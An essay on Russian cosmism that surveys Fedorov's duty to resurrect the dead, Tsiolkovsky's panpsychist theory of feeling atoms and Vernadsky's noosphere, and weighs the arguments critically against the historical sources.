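# Russian cosmism and the project of perfecting the universe through reason

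## The three thinkers and the claims they share

Around 1970, Soviet writers began to use the label "Russian cosmism" for earlier Russian thinkers who gave humanity an active part in transforming nature and the cosmos. Most accounts include three of them. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, taught that the living have a duty to bring every dead person back to life. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher who worked out the basic mathematics of space rocketry, believed that every atom can feel and that reason ought to rid the universe of suffering. Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist, argued that human thought was becoming a force in the Earth's geological history. All three expected reason to take over work that nature does blindly or leaves undone, though they agreed on much less than the common label suggests.

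### Lives and writings

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of Prince Pavel Gagarin and took his surname from his godfather. He taught in provincial schools before moving to Moscow, where he worked for twenty-five years in the library of the Rumiantsev Museum, now the Russian State Library. *Navigating Spaceship Earth* (Young, 2013) describes him as a bachelor who slept on a trunk with a book for a pillow, refused every promotion and gave away most of his small salary. When readers ordered books, he often added others that they had never heard of but turned out to need. Very few of these readers knew he had a philosophy. Those who did included Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, though Young thinks they adopted its moral and religious ideas but not its technological ones.

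Fedorov published none of it. *Editorial—Russian Cosmism* (2018), in the art journal e-flux, attributes this to modesty and perhaps to a fear that the Orthodox Church would excommunicate him. Soon after 1900 he began a full statement of his ideas, but he died before finishing it. Two disciples brought out a first volume of *The Philosophy of the Common Task* in 1906 and a second in 1913. According to the historian Siddiqi's *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (2016), the first volume ran to 480 copies, and the disciples gave both volumes to a small circle of interested intellectuals instead of selling them. Before 1906, therefore, people knew Fedorov's philosophy only from conversation, letters or manuscript. A Soviet edition of his selected writings did not appear until 1982.

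Tsiolkovsky was nearly deaf and mostly self-taught. He read in Moscow's libraries as a teenager, from 1873 to 1876, and then taught in small towns, settling in Kaluga in 1892. In 1903 he published the paper that made him famous, a mathematical demonstration that a liquid-fuel rocket could carry people into space. Siddiqi considers the paper and its supplements, which followed up to 1914, the world's first coherent mathematical treatment of spaceflight. The Soviet government gave Tsiolkovsky a pension for life in 1921, but Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, writes that he remained poor through the 1920s and that academic scientists ignored him as an amateur. Official honours came in his last years.

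From 1914, starting with a booklet called *Nirvana*, Tsiolkovsky printed his philosophical essays in Kaluga at his own expense. The fullest of them is *Monism of the Universe* (1925). Sixty-eight of his philosophical works appeared in his lifetime and even more stayed in manuscript, so he wrote far more on philosophy than on rocketry. Mikhail Epstein writes in Filosofia's encyclopedia entry *Cosmism* (2021) that the Soviet state suppressed Tsiolkovsky's philosophy. Hagemeister writes instead that nobody ever banned it, but the print runs were so small that the booklets soon became rare. Tsiolkovsky wrote the short essay "Cosmic Philosophy" a few months before his death in 1935, but it first appeared in 1981, in an edited form. The Russian Academy of Sciences put his whole archive online only in 2008.

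Unlike the other two, Vernadsky had a successful academic and public career. The son of an economist in St Petersburg, he studied mineralogy there, became a professor at Moscow University, sat in the imperial parliament as a liberal, and resigned his chair in 1911 in protest at government policy. During the First World War he proposed and led a state commission to survey Russia's natural resources. He was also the first president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences. His *Geochemistry* appeared in 1924 and *The Biosphere* in 1926. *The Biosphere* dealt with the outer region of the Earth that living things occupy and chemically change. He later added the concept of the *noosphere* (from the Greek *nous*, mind), the state of the biosphere once human scientific thought has become a geological force in it. He shared this concept with two French thinkers, Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de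 Chardin. Vernadsky did not need disciples or a private press to reach his readers, and he won a Stalin Prize in 1943.

### The setting

The oldest element of cosmism was religious. Eastern Christianity ranks Easter above Christmas, and Epstein connects this with an emphasis on bodily resurrection and on *theosis*, or deification, the hope that God will transfigure human flesh and, with it, all living beings and the whole substance of the universe. A believer with this hope already saw the present world as unfinished, but the Church did not teach that people should complete it themselves through engineering.

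Darwinism pointed the same way from a different starting point. If humans had descended from other species, there was no obvious reason to think evolution would end with them. Vernadsky's father gave him *On the Origin of Species* when he was a boy. Tsiolkovsky owned books by Ernst Haeckel, the German biologist whose mixture of evolution and philosophy sold very widely in Russia. Tsiolkovsky also drew on Carl du Prel, a Bavarian writer who combined Darwin with occultism and applied natural selection to planets as well as organisms. Hagemeister gives even more weight to Theosophy, the esoteric movement that Helena Blavatsky founded, which taught that humanity would rise to higher and less bodily forms. Kaluga was one of its main Russian centres. So these readers often encountered evolution as a process with a purpose, which it does not have in Darwin's own theory.

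Science also had great prestige. Siddiqi describes how new university disciplines, rapid industrialisation and private publishers together created a mass public for it in the last decades of the empire. Leading scientists such as the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev sat on the boards of popular publishing houses, one of which, Soikin, issued more than 80 million books. Translations of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells sold alongside them. After the revolution of 1917, the mood became almost millenarian. Kiev and Moscow held exhibitions on space travel in 1925 and 1927, and people with no mathematical training wrote to one another about rockets. Fedorov died before the revolution, but his later readers, and Tsiolkovsky's, lived in a country whose government had promised to remake society and soon promised to remake nature too.

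### What they had in common, and what they did not

Epstein briefly defines cosmism as "a philosophy of active evolutionism", which holds that the human mind can and must regulate and transform the laws of nature. This claim has several steps that need different kinds of support.

All three thinkers believed that nature is unfinished. Nobody chose drought, disease or death, and the cosmists refused to accept them as unchangeable conditions of life. They also believed that nature has produced human beings who can understand the rest of it and act on it, so reason can continue where blind processes stop. Many engineers of the period would have agreed with these claims, but the cosmists added that humanity has a duty, or else a destiny, to finish nature, and that this work extends beyond the Earth.

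The cosmists differed on whether perfecting the universe was a duty or a destiny. Fedorov wrote of a duty that binds every human being. Anyone who claims this has to explain what people owe, and to whom, and must allow that they may fail to do it. Tsiolkovsky also spoke of ethics, but in Young's reading he took the cosmos to be rationally ordered already and on its way to perfection, which makes human effort part of a process under way with or without us. That claim needs evidence about where the universe is heading, which is hard to find. Vernadsky wrote as a geologist about a transition on one planet, a stage comparable to the first appearance of life. Showing that such a transition is real would not settle whether anyone ought to welcome it.

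Their attitudes to nature differ just as much. Fedorov opened a key section of his book with the words "Nature—This is our enemy". By Epstein's own account, Vernadsky believed that thought allows humanity to cooperate with nature as one part of a living whole. The general definition includes transforming the laws of nature, so it fits Fedorov better than Vernadsky.

They disagreed even more about death. Fedorov regarded it as a disaster that people must undo, one person at a time. Tsiolkovsky called it an illusion, because he thought a person's atoms last for ever and go on to live in other bodies. Hagemeister considers the two positions incompatible, and they do seem to be, since there is no point in raising the dead if nobody has really died. The three also differed on religion. Fedorov was a devout Orthodox believer, Vernadsky was not religious in any traditional sense, and Tsiolkovsky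 rewrote the Gospels to suit what he called his "scientific faith".

The three thinkers did not form a school. Young, who is sympathetic to them, writes that the cosmists did not see themselves as a school and share a core of themes only in retrospect. The e-flux editors, who admire them, concede that cosmism has no single vision or unified theory, and that its ideas can look incoherent side by side.

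Several accounts describe Fedorov as Tsiolkovsky's teacher. Young writes that Fedorov, a librarian, brought the penniless boy stacks of books, set him problems and helped him with money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov* also calls Fedorov his mentor, and Epstein writes that Tsiolkovsky thought of himself as a disciple. Siddiqi checked the manuscript of Tsiolkovsky's autobiography and found evidence of much less contact. In the version that editors printed in 1939, after Tsiolkovsky's death, he "met" Fedorov at a Moscow library, but in his own pencilled notes he only "noticed" him there and strongly implied that the two never spoke. Tsiolkovsky mentioned Fedorov nowhere else in his writings, and he credited Jules Verne for the idea of exploring space by rocket.

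The handwritten notes are better evidence than retellings from decades later, so the story of the apprenticeship should probably be discarded. Fedorov could still have had a weaker influence on Tsiolkovsky. An early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well reported, on the family's word, that Tsiolkovsky had learned of Fedorov's philosophy from magazine articles as an adult, and Siddiqi thinks it more than likely that he was aware of *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. Siddiqi doubts that Vernadsky had ever heard of Fedorov. A common setting explains the similarities among the three at least as well as a chain of teaching does.

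### Four terms and three questions

*Panpsychism* is the view that all matter has some degree of feeling or experience. *Monism*, as Tsiolkovsky used the word, means that everything in the universe consists of one substance and obeys one set of laws. The two views are independent, since a strict materialist is a monist who thinks that stones feel nothing. Tsiolkovsky held both, which let him treat the welfare of a person and that of a particle as the same kind of question.

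*Transhumanism* is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Epstein dates the movement to the West in the 1980s, long after all three men had died. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for more capable minds to take humanity's place. These minds could be our remote descendants, visitors from elsewhere or something we build, so a successionist need not share the usual transhumanist hope that people now alive, or their children, will benefit. The idea predates the term, as du Prel already considered it possible in 1885 that a higher form of organisation would replace man on Earth, and Hagemeister finds the same belief in Tsiolkovsky.

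The idea that reason should perfect the universe means very little unless its proponents explain what counts as perfection, for whose benefit people should seek it, and what happens to those who fall short.

Perfection could mean that nobody dies, that nobody suffers, that reason governs everything, or that the world is orderly and beautiful. These goals can conflict. A universe may contain no suffering because everyone in it is happy, or because nobody is left to suffer. A society of excellent reasoners might still be mortal and might accept being so.

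The question of who benefits is easier to overlook, because talk of "humanity" or "the cosmos" tends to hide it. The beneficiaries might be particular people, each of whom counts and none of whom can stand in for another, or they might be the species, life on Earth as a whole, or matter itself. Suppose someone proposes to replace an unhappy being with a wiser and happier one. If benefits belong to individuals, the unhappy being gains nothing, but if they belong to the species or the universe, the exchange may look like an improvement.

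Every standard of perfection creates a class of beings who do not meet it, and if the standard is high enough, that class includes everyone now alive. Those in charge of the project might raise up those who fall short, wait for them, leave them behind or get rid of them. It also matters who judges, and whether those who fail have any say in what follows.

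## Fedorov's common task: the duty to resurrect the dead

Fedorov's "common task" was the duty of all the living to work together to master nature and bring every dead person back to life. He meant literally that people would use science to rebuild the bodies of their ancestors, who would live in them again. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, he began to explain his ideas in conversation in 1851 and to write about them at length in the second half of the 1870s. Elisabeth Koutaissoff and Marilyn Minto translated an abridged selection of his writings into English as *What Was Man Created For?* (Fedorov, 1990).

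Fedorov used two Russian words for what English calls "resurrection". In a thesis on him, Medzibrodszky translates *voskresenie* as "passive resurrection" and *voskreshenie* as "active resurrection". Believers wait for God to bring about the passive kind, while people carry out the active kind themselves. Dobieszewski explains the difference through two scenes in the Gospels. Christ's own resurrection came from the bond between God the Father and his Son, and humans can no more imitate it than create a world from nothing. But Christ also raised Lazarus, and Fedorov took this as an example for everyone to follow. He therefore regarded the common task as Christianity put into practice, and resignation to death as a false version of Christianity.

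### The argument for the duty

Fedorov argued that death comes from the blind forces of nature and is not a necessary part of being human. He believed that the living owe their lives to the dead, and that anyone who can return what they owe must do so. He concluded that everyone alive must join in the work of active resurrection.

Fedorov came to his claim about death by thinking about famine. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), the most sympathetic of his recent readers, connect his thought in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* with the droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891 that killed people across much of the world. A drought has physical causes, and people accept it as fate only until they understand them. Fedorov extended this reasoning to death in general. He thought death was a condition with causes, like a disease, and that a person who escaped it would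 still be fully human. He also proposed a stricter definition of death, by which nobody has died yet, because a person is really dead only after people have tried every means of restoring life that exists in nature or that humanity could ever discover.

Fedorov puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that resurrection is impossible, and he was partly entitled to do so. Many of the deaths that his contemporaries thought unavoidable, above all those of small children, turned out to be preventable. However, reversing a death is different from preventing one. Someone could have put out a fire that destroyed a letter, but afterwards there may be no way to find out what the letter said. Fedorov's whole argument depends on the assumption that nothing about the dead is ever lost beyond recovery, and he gave very little evidence for it.

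Everyone owes their life to their parents and earlier ancestors, but Fedorov also saw a darker debt to the dead. Parents spend their strength on children who then take their place, and each generation eats food grown in soil that contains the remains of earlier ones, which he regarded as a hidden form of cannibalism. Chepurin and Dubilet treat this mainly as a question of justice. On their reading, the living have built their world on the ashes of people sacrificed for the future, and any decent politics has to begin with these victims.

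It is less clear that all this amounts to a debt. Nobody asks to be born, and we don't usually think people must repay a gift they didn't ask for, still less repay it in kind. A creditor can also cancel a debt, and many parents would say their children owe them nothing. Love was another motive available to Fedorov. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him as saying that to love one's forefathers is to be sad that they died, and that this sadness requires people to actually resurrect them, because a memory of one's father is not one's father. Love better explains why a son would want to do this. But it moves only those who feel it, and nobody feels much for a fourth-century ancestor whose name is lost, so Fedorov needed the debt to give everyone a duty to all the dead.

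A duty also requires that the person who owes it be able to fulfil it. No one can raise the dead now, so the living could owe at most an effort to find out whether it is possible. This weaker duty is easier to defend because it doesn't require confidence of success, but it competes with other claims on the same time and money. A critic might say that medical care for the living matters more than research into resurrection. The common task largely avoids this conflict in its early stages because it begins with preventing famine and disease. The conflict would become serious only later, when the living were well fed and all the remaining work was for the dead.

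Fedorov insisted that everyone must take part because he thought any smaller project divides people. Nations and classes pursue their goals against other nations and classes, but everybody dies and everybody has lost someone. Chepurin and Dubilet see this shared mortality as the basis of his whole philosophy. Mortality gives everyone a reason to care about the task, though not quite a duty to work on it.

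### Kinship and unkinship

Fedorov called the present state of the world "unkinship". He applied the word to the way people treat one another, as strangers or competitors, and to nature's relation to people, since nature produces each generation by removing the one before. He thought neither problem could be solved without the other, because people who are short of food will fight over land, and while they are fighting they will not do the work that would end the shortage.

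Fedorov used kinship as more than a figure of speech for goodwill. He contrasted it with citizenship, which can in principle extend to everyone on Earth but takes no account of ancestry. As he put it, world citizenship is universal in space and not in time. Someone else can also fill the position of a citizen or a comrade, but nobody can replace a brother or a mother. If a stranger took a dead mother's place and did everything she used to do, even better than she had, her children would still have lost her. Fedorov asked people to regard all the dead in this way, so he could not accept any improvement of humanity that consisted of exchanging some people for others.

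Fedorov blamed unkinship on several divisions in society. He thought the division between the learned and the unlearned was the worst, worse than that between rich and poor. The learned think without acting, and the unlearned work without the knowledge they need. Philosophers and scientists therefore describe the world as it is and come to treat its present order as permanent. Fedorov answered that ideas are "projective" rather than subjective or objective, meaning that they are plans for changing things. He wanted the learned to stop being a separate class and become a temporary commission working for everybody else.

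Like Marx, Fedorov held that industry created a landless working class by driving peasants off the soil. Chepurin and Dubilet show that he added a complaint Marx did not make, that peasants who left for the city also left the graves of their ancestors. He called this "expatriation" and thought it left people unable to do their duty to the dead. He criticised socialists for addressing only wealth and poverty, when he thought the deepest inequality was between the living and the dead. He wrote that poverty will last as long as death does. This seems to be an exaggeration, since a mortal society could share its goods equally, though some people would still live eighty years and others five.

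### The programme

Fedorov called the practical part of the task the "regulation of nature", and it began with the weather. In 1891, while crops were failing across much of Russia, experimenters in Texas set off explosives to try to make rain. Fedorov was delighted to read about them. He reasoned that if explosions could bring rain, armies already had the equipment to prevent famine, and soldiers could fire at the sky instead of at each other. He also liked an older proposal by Vasily Karazin, the founder of Kharkiv University, to send lightning conductors up on balloons and draw electricity from the upper air. The Texas trials never showed that explosions cause rain, but Fedorov's reasoning did not depend on this method. He wanted a task that was urgent for peasants, required scientists and gave armies something to do other than fight, and controlling the weather met all three requirements.

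Later, regulation would extend to the human body. People now get their bodies from a process they neither planned nor understand, and sustain them by eating other living things. Fedorov expected them to learn to build their own tissues and organs, and eventually to live on air, light and simple minerals. They would then no longer need to kill for food, and could survive in places without it.

The same knowledge would allow them to rebuild the dead. Fedorov pictured each person's remains as particles scattered through the soil, and possibly far beyond the Earth, which investigators would have to trace and reassemble. He supposed that particles from the same body might keep some sign of it. Children would help by studying themselves, since they carry features of their parents. The work would start with those who had died most recently. Once alive, they would help to resurrect their own parents,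 who would in turn resurrect theirs, and so on back to the first human beings. Fedorov also expected that the energy people now put into having children would go into restoring their ancestors, so that births would end.

Earth could not house everyone who had ever lived, a number roughly estimated at more than a hundred billion. Fedorov saw that the resurrected generations would need other planets, so his reason for space travel had nothing to do with curiosity or conquest. He also imagined people steering the Earth itself out of its orbit like a ship. He thought that settling the resurrected across the universe would give them somewhere to live and bring reason to a universe that lacked it.

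Fedorov also wanted cemeteries to become the centres of settlements again, as they had been in villages, with schools, museums, cathedrals and observatories around them. Children would learn science next to the graves of the people for whose sake they were learning it. He contrasted this with the commercial exhibitions of his day, where science was used to produce and display goods he called "trifles". Chepurin and Dubilet trace both the cemetery institutions and his cosmic plans to his criticism of modern Western society. A community could build the schools without solving any scientific problem, although they would do little to bring resurrection nearer.

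Fedorov called nature a temporary enemy and a permanent friend, and objected only to its blindness. In a late essay he described the common task as natural, created in us by nature and reaching consciousness through us. According to the entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, he saw in evolution a tendency towards consciousness and reason, which were to perfect the world deliberately once humans appeared. Perfecting nature therefore meant giving it the foresight it lacked, so that it would stop destroying what it had made.

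### Against progress and the superman

Despite his plan to resurrect the dead, Fedorov detested progress, which he defined as the self-elevation of sons above their fathers and of the living above the dead. A generation that believes in progress sees earlier ones only as preparation for itself, judges them, and expects its children to do the same to it. He called this "generational egoism" and wrote that "progress is true hell". He believed humanity's real work was to rescue the victims of progress from that hell.

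Fedorov's criticism was partly that people copied progress from nature. In the nineteenth-century view of evolution, better forms arise by pushing out worse ones. Chepurin and Dubilet emphasise that Fedorov saw progress as the same process continued in human life, with one generation displacing another. In his view, people who took pride in their progress were acting as tools of the blind force that kills them. His alternative, which later writers named "active evolution", was supposed to add to what existed without removing anything.

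A defender of progress can answer that nobody has to despise the dead in order to want vaccines. Parents often hope that their children will live better than they did, and a daughter who recovers from an illness that killed her grandmother has not wronged her grandmother. This is surely right about medicine, and Fedorov wanted such improvements himself. His criticism applies to the stronger view that a better future makes up for what earlier people suffered. That future does not compensate the people who suffered, because others receive its benefits.

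Fedorov saw Friedrich Nietzsche's superman, a higher type of human being who creates his own values, as progress in its worst form. He wrote a number of notes on Nietzsche in his last years. Fedorov himself wanted people to surpass present-day humanity by becoming immortal and making their own bodies, but he objected to anyone doing so alone. In his view, a man who raises himself above his own kind repeats the offence of the son who raises himself above his father, and winning immortality for himself and a few equals would make that offence permanent. Fedorov accepted the word "superman" if it applied to everybody, including the dead, and if people gained power over blind nature instead of over one another.

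Fedorov held as a general principle that personal perfection is possible, but "only within general perfection", a passage the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the English selection. He added that people now living cannot become immortal unless the dead are resurrected. As a biological claim this is probably false, because a drug that stopped ageing would work whether or not anyone had been resurrected. He presumably meant that people who accepted endless life for themselves while leaving their parents dead would not be perfect, however long they lived. By this standard, a world of wise and happy immortals would still be a failure if it had come about by abandoning anyone.

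### Would the risen be the same people?

Fedorov's project requires that the resurrected person be the one who died, because a son who owes his father a life does not meet that obligation by giving life to his father's double. Fedorov rejected memory as a substitute for the dead, and he would have had to reject a replica for the same reason. So he needed to explain what makes the rebuilt person the original one.

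Fedorov addressed materialists who held that the body is a machine and that consciousness comes from it as bile comes from the liver. If so, he told them, put the machine together again and consciousness will return to it. This is a good reply to a materialist who says that resurrection is impossible in principle, but it does not show *whose* consciousness would return. A materialist can agree that the reassembled body would think and would remember the dead man's life, and still ask whether this is the same man or a new one with his memories.

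Collecting a dead person's original particles, as Fedorov planned, would not be enough to bring back the same person. Intuitively, a watch that a repairer takes apart and puts back together is the same watch, while one made from new parts to the same design is a copy. But living bodies exchange most of their material while they are alive. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen pointed out the consequence in "The Possibility of Resurrection" (1978). Suppose that none of the atoms in an old man's body were in it when he was ten. Someone could then build one body from the boy's atoms and another from the dying man's atoms at the same time. The two bodies cannot both be him, so having the original atoms is not sufficient for being the original person. It does not appear to be necessary either, because the old man was the same person as the boy without having any of the boy's atoms.

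A related difficulty is that different people may have shared the same particles. Christian theologians had already discussed this in connection with cannibals, asking who gets the flesh if one man eats another and both are to rise. Augustine thought it should go back to its first owner and that God would make up the other man's loss. The problem is an ordinary one in Fedorov's account of the debt, since he believed that we all feed on the dust of our ancestors.

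The problem of shared atoms is probably smaller than it sounds. An adult body contains about 16 kilograms of carbon, so a hundred billion bodies would contain 1.6 × 10¹² kilograms. The air, the oceans, the soil and living things together hold very roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ kilograms. If all this carbon mixed evenly, only about four in every hundred thousand carbon atoms in a person's body at death would also have been in someone else's body at death. The real share would be higher where families farmed the same ground for centuries, especially for minerals that stay in the soil. Even so, most people could get back nearly all their atoms, and those resurrecting them could replace the few missing ones with other atoms.

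Filling gaps with replacement atoms, however, undermines the reason for collecting the original particles. If the father is still the father with a few replacements, it is hard to say why he would not be with all of his atoms replaced. Modern physics adds to Fedorov's difficulty, because two atoms of the same isotope in the same state are identical, so a carbon atom carries no trace of the body it came from. A rebuilder would instead need to know how the atoms were arranged, and mixing destroys that information even if every atom survives.

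As an Orthodox Christian, Fedorov could appeal to the soul. If the soul outlives the body and returns to it, the risen man is the original because he has the original soul. This solves the problem of copies but weakens the project. The choice of atoms no longer matters, and human beings no longer take the decisive step, since they can prepare a body but can't make a soul enter it. Fedorov thought of people as instruments through which God acts, so he may have been content with this, but it brings active resurrection much closer to the passive kind. People without his faith, including today's advocates of preserving brains in the cold or copying minds into computers, have to settle the question of identity another way.

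### Murderers, and people who would rather stay dead

Fedorov accepted that the duty to resurrect everyone included murderers and tyrants. He wrote that history ought to be a resurrection and not a court of judgement, and he thought it typical of progress to put one's ancestors on trial. The traditional picture of the Last Judgement disgusted him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing a salvation in which sinners suffer for ever and the righteous spend eternity watching them, which he considered inferior to the salvation of all. Resurrection would undo the worst part of a murderer's crime by bringing his victim back to life, though she might not want to live in the same universe as him.

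Vladimir Solovyov read Fedorov's manuscript with enthusiasm and told him that he accepted the project entirely, but he later added a reservation in a letter to Fedorov in 1882. Physical resurrection could not be a goal in itself, he wrote, because bringing people back while they still wanted to devour each other, "at the stage of cannibalism", would be both impossible and undesirable. People would have to change morally and spiritually, and Solovyov thought that this was work for religion before it was work for science.

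Fedorov had a reply, since he never expected unreformed people to carry out the task. The living would have to overcome their divisions before they could raise anyone, and by then they would have removed the hunger and insecurity that set people against each other. A risen tyrant would have nothing to seize and a duty to help raise his own parents. This reply works better for the people who do the raising than for those they raise. The tyrant took no part in the work that reformed his descendants, so he would wake with the character he died with unless they altered it while rebuilding him. If they did, that would be a new reason to doubt that he was the same person.

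Nikolai Berdyaev, a religious philosopher whom Fedorov influenced, went further in a 1915 essay. He admired Fedorov's refusal to accept salvation for only a few, and ranked his moral sense high among Christian thinkers. But he thought Fedorov was naive to treat evil as a result of ignorance and blind nature that knowledge and organisation could cure. Berdyaev believed that people do evil freely, and often knowingly. He also complained that a humanity devoted to restoring its past would have no room to create anything new. The objection about evil is hard to dismiss, since comfortable, well-educated people have committed some great crimes. Fedorov's demand that politics give way to physics assumes that people who control nature will have little left to fight about, which history only partly supports. The complaint about creativity is weaker, because people who redesign their bodies and settle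 the planets would be creating a good deal that is new, although they would have no more children.

Fedorov said much less about those who would not wish to return. Someone may have died by suicide, after a long life she considered complete, or believing she would be with God. Nobody can ask her beforehand. If the duty to raise her is a debt, she ought to be able to waive it, as any creditor can, and a descendant who raised her against her recorded wishes would be ignoring that waiver. Fedorov could answer that she formed her wish in a world of pain and decay, and should see the restored world before deciding. That is a fair argument for waking her once, but not for keeping her alive if she then asks to die. It is not obvious that anyone would let her die in a universe whose whole purpose was to abolish death.

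Fedorov's chain of sons and fathers ends with the first human couple, as in Genesis. But if humans descend from other animals, as Darwin argued, each earlier generation was slightly less human, so the debt for life has no natural end and it is unclear who counts as "everyone". Fedorov also felt no obligation to the people who would never be born once births ceased. His version of perfection includes everyone who has lived, but it does not aim at the largest possible number of good lives.

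### A duty without police

Fedorov's common task binds every human being and includes control of the climate, the body and reproduction, so it sounds like a programme for a very powerful state. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov places Fedorov among the forerunners of Stalinism. In his account, Fedorov saw human life as something to transform radically in the name of an idea, and the Soviet state under Stalin later attempted such a transformation by force.

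Chepurin and Dubilet reject the comparison. They argue that states that set out to improve a population decide whose lives will flourish, leave others to die, and excuse these deaths by pointing to the future. Fedorov began with the dead and allowed no one to be abandoned. He also disapproved of force. He wrote that a society that cannot manage without surveillance, coercion and punishment is not yet adult, and the common task was meant to show that humanity had grown up. On that view, forced labour for the resurrection would be a sign that the task had failed.

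This account of how Fedorov's aims differ from Stalin's is convincing, but it does not fully answer the charge of coercion, because people can use force for the dead as easily as for the future. Fedorov was a monarchist who expected the Russian tsar to lead the work as a father to everyone. He wanted compulsory education and universal military service, with conscripts fighting drought and disease. Chepurin and Dubilet, who present the project as a kind of communism of the living and the dead, emphasize the peasant commune much more than the monarchy. Fedorov probably saw no contradiction here, since a good son does not experience his father's authority as compulsion, but people who do not regard the tsar as their father might.

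A duty can bind everyone even if no one has the right to enforce it. People ought to be grateful and to visit their parents, but we would not send the police to make them. Fedorov could have said the same of the common task, and his remarks on coercion point toward this view. But he also wrote that if people refused the task, the resurrection would come from God alone and would save only an elect, while the rest would suffer eternal punishment. "I believe this literally," he added. This belief makes it hard to hold that the duty should not be enforced. If the fate of all the dead may depend on whether humanity unites, someone who declines to take part risks far more than his own salvation, and a person who believed this would find it very difficult to leave him alone.

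## Tsiolkovsky's panpsychism: atoms that feel and never die

Tsiolkovsky believed that it is the atoms in a living body that feel, and that they pass from one body to another forever. Fedorov had no good answer to how the same person could be brought back from the dead. Tsiolkovsky thought nobody needed to be brought back, because the atoms that feel survive a person's death and become part of other living things.

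Tsiolkovsky published the theory in 1925, in *Monism of the Universe*, and kept explaining it for the next ten years because he felt that many readers had missed its main conclusions. His most systematic explanation is *Theorems of Life*, an addendum to the book that he typed between 1928 and 1930 and that was apparently not published until 2001. In it, he uses "spirit" to mean any part of the world that can feel happiness or sorrow, and such a part is always material. He uses "atom" to mean the simplest particle of matter, which might be the chemist's atom, the electron or something not yet discovered.

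### Why all matter should feel

In *Monism of the Universe*, Tsiolkovsky distinguished being *responsive* from being *sensitive*. Every body is responsive, since heat, pressure or light changes its size, shape or colour. An organism is also sensitive, meaning that it finds some things pleasant and others unpleasant. The mercury in a thermometer is clearly responsive, but Tsiolkovsky had to show that it is also sensitive.

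One of Tsiolkovsky's arguments that all matter is already alive starts from food and growth. An egg turns ordinary matter into an animal, and the animal keeps replacing its substance with matter from outside. Matter that lay in the soil last year can therefore feel pain this year. He considered the objection that animals use only some of the ninety-two elements then known, and replied that other elements might play the same role under other conditions and that elements can change into one another.

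This conclusion is stronger than the argument allows. Tsiolkovsky showed at most that any matter could come to feel, but the rest of his theory depends on matter already feeling. A lump of iron can become part of a clock without having kept time, even faintly, before. In the published English translation of the theorem, all matter is alive "at its core", but in the Russian text of *Theorems of Life* it is alive *v zachatke*, "in embryo", which is closer to the "potentially alive" of *Monism*.

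Tsiolkovsky made a more ingenious argument in *Sensation, Life and Death* (1934). He reasoned that living things, from the largest animals to the disease agents that pass through the finest filters, differ only in degree, so if the large ones feel, the small ones do too. When a single-celled creature is divided, each part lives and grows into a whole, so each part was already alive. Removing atoms from one part, one at a time, may make its life simpler at each step, but life can't vanish all at once. He concluded that the last atom must be the simplest living being.

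The biology is partly wrong, since a piece of an amoeba without the nucleus soon dies. The same reasoning would also imply, falsely, that a single water molecule is a liquid, since nobody can say how many molecules make a drop. A panpsychist can answer that liquidity has borderline cases and feeling does not, because a creature either feels something, however dim, or feels nothing. If single atoms felt nothing, feeling would have to begin with the addition of one particular atom, which seems arbitrary. But sudden changes occur in nature, as when water freezes, so an abrupt beginning would be strange but possible.

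His third argument rests on monism. In *My Philosophy* (1932) he reasoned that the universe consists of a single thing, matter, and that some matter in living bodies certainly feels. He concluded that the rest must feel too, since otherwise matter would not be a single thing. *Monistic Materialism* (1931) draws its evidence for this unity largely from astronomy. The lines in starlight match those of elements on Earth, and he thought all the elements consisted of hydrogen. The astronomy was sound, but the same material can have different properties in different arrangements. For example, diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but only diamond scratches glass.

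The philosopher Galen Strawson made a better version of this argument in "Realistic Monism" (2006). He argued that the arrangement of particles can explain hardness, because hardness is only a matter of how particles hold together, but that no arrangement of wholly unfeeling particles would explain why anything feels. He concluded that some feeling must belong to the basic ingredients of matter. Panpsychism is still a minority view, and its opponents answer either that science will find the explanation or that people may be unable to understand it. Strawson at least gave a reason, as Tsiolkovsky had not, to think that feeling differs from properties like hardness. Tsiolkovsky sometimes relied instead on the fact that "dead" matter responds to heat and pressure as living matter does, although he had distinguished responding from feeling.

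The position was not new in Tsiolkovsky's time. Haeckel, whose books he owned, had written that all matter is "endowed with feeling (pleasure and pain)" and with the power of motion. *Panpsychism and Panbiotism* quotes this passage to criticise it. Haeckel found this feeling in the attraction and repulsion of atoms. His view closely resembles Tsiolkovsky's, but this does not prove that Tsiolkovsky took the idea from him.

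### How much an atom feels

Tsiolkovsky's atom has no thoughts, memory or will. He compared it to a gramophone record, which is silent until something makes it vibrate and then produces laughter, barking or the sound of an orchestra. In *The Wandering of Atoms*, another addendum to *Monism*, he imagined identical elastic plates, one mewing, another playing the violin and a third speaking the words of the Buddha. The plates differ only in what shakes them. In the same way, an atom in a brain takes part in joy or pain because the brain's activity shakes it, and an atom in a rock lies still. He was annoyed when readers confused his atoms with Leibniz's monads, the simple perceiving substances that Leibniz thought made up the world. He thought Leibniz had given each monad the complex properties of a brain, whereas his own atom stays the same everywhere, like a brick in a palace or a rubbish heap.

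Tsiolkovsky thought that feeling grows with organisation, and above all with the number of nerve centres in the brain. In his view, single-celled creatures live in almost complete calm, insects feel a little, fish feel more and human beings feel most. In *Citizens of the Universe* (1933), he wrote that outside the higher animals the word "feeling" has only "mathematical value", like the mass of a speck of dust too small to be worth weighing, so his panpsychism gives no reason to worry about the feelings of stones.

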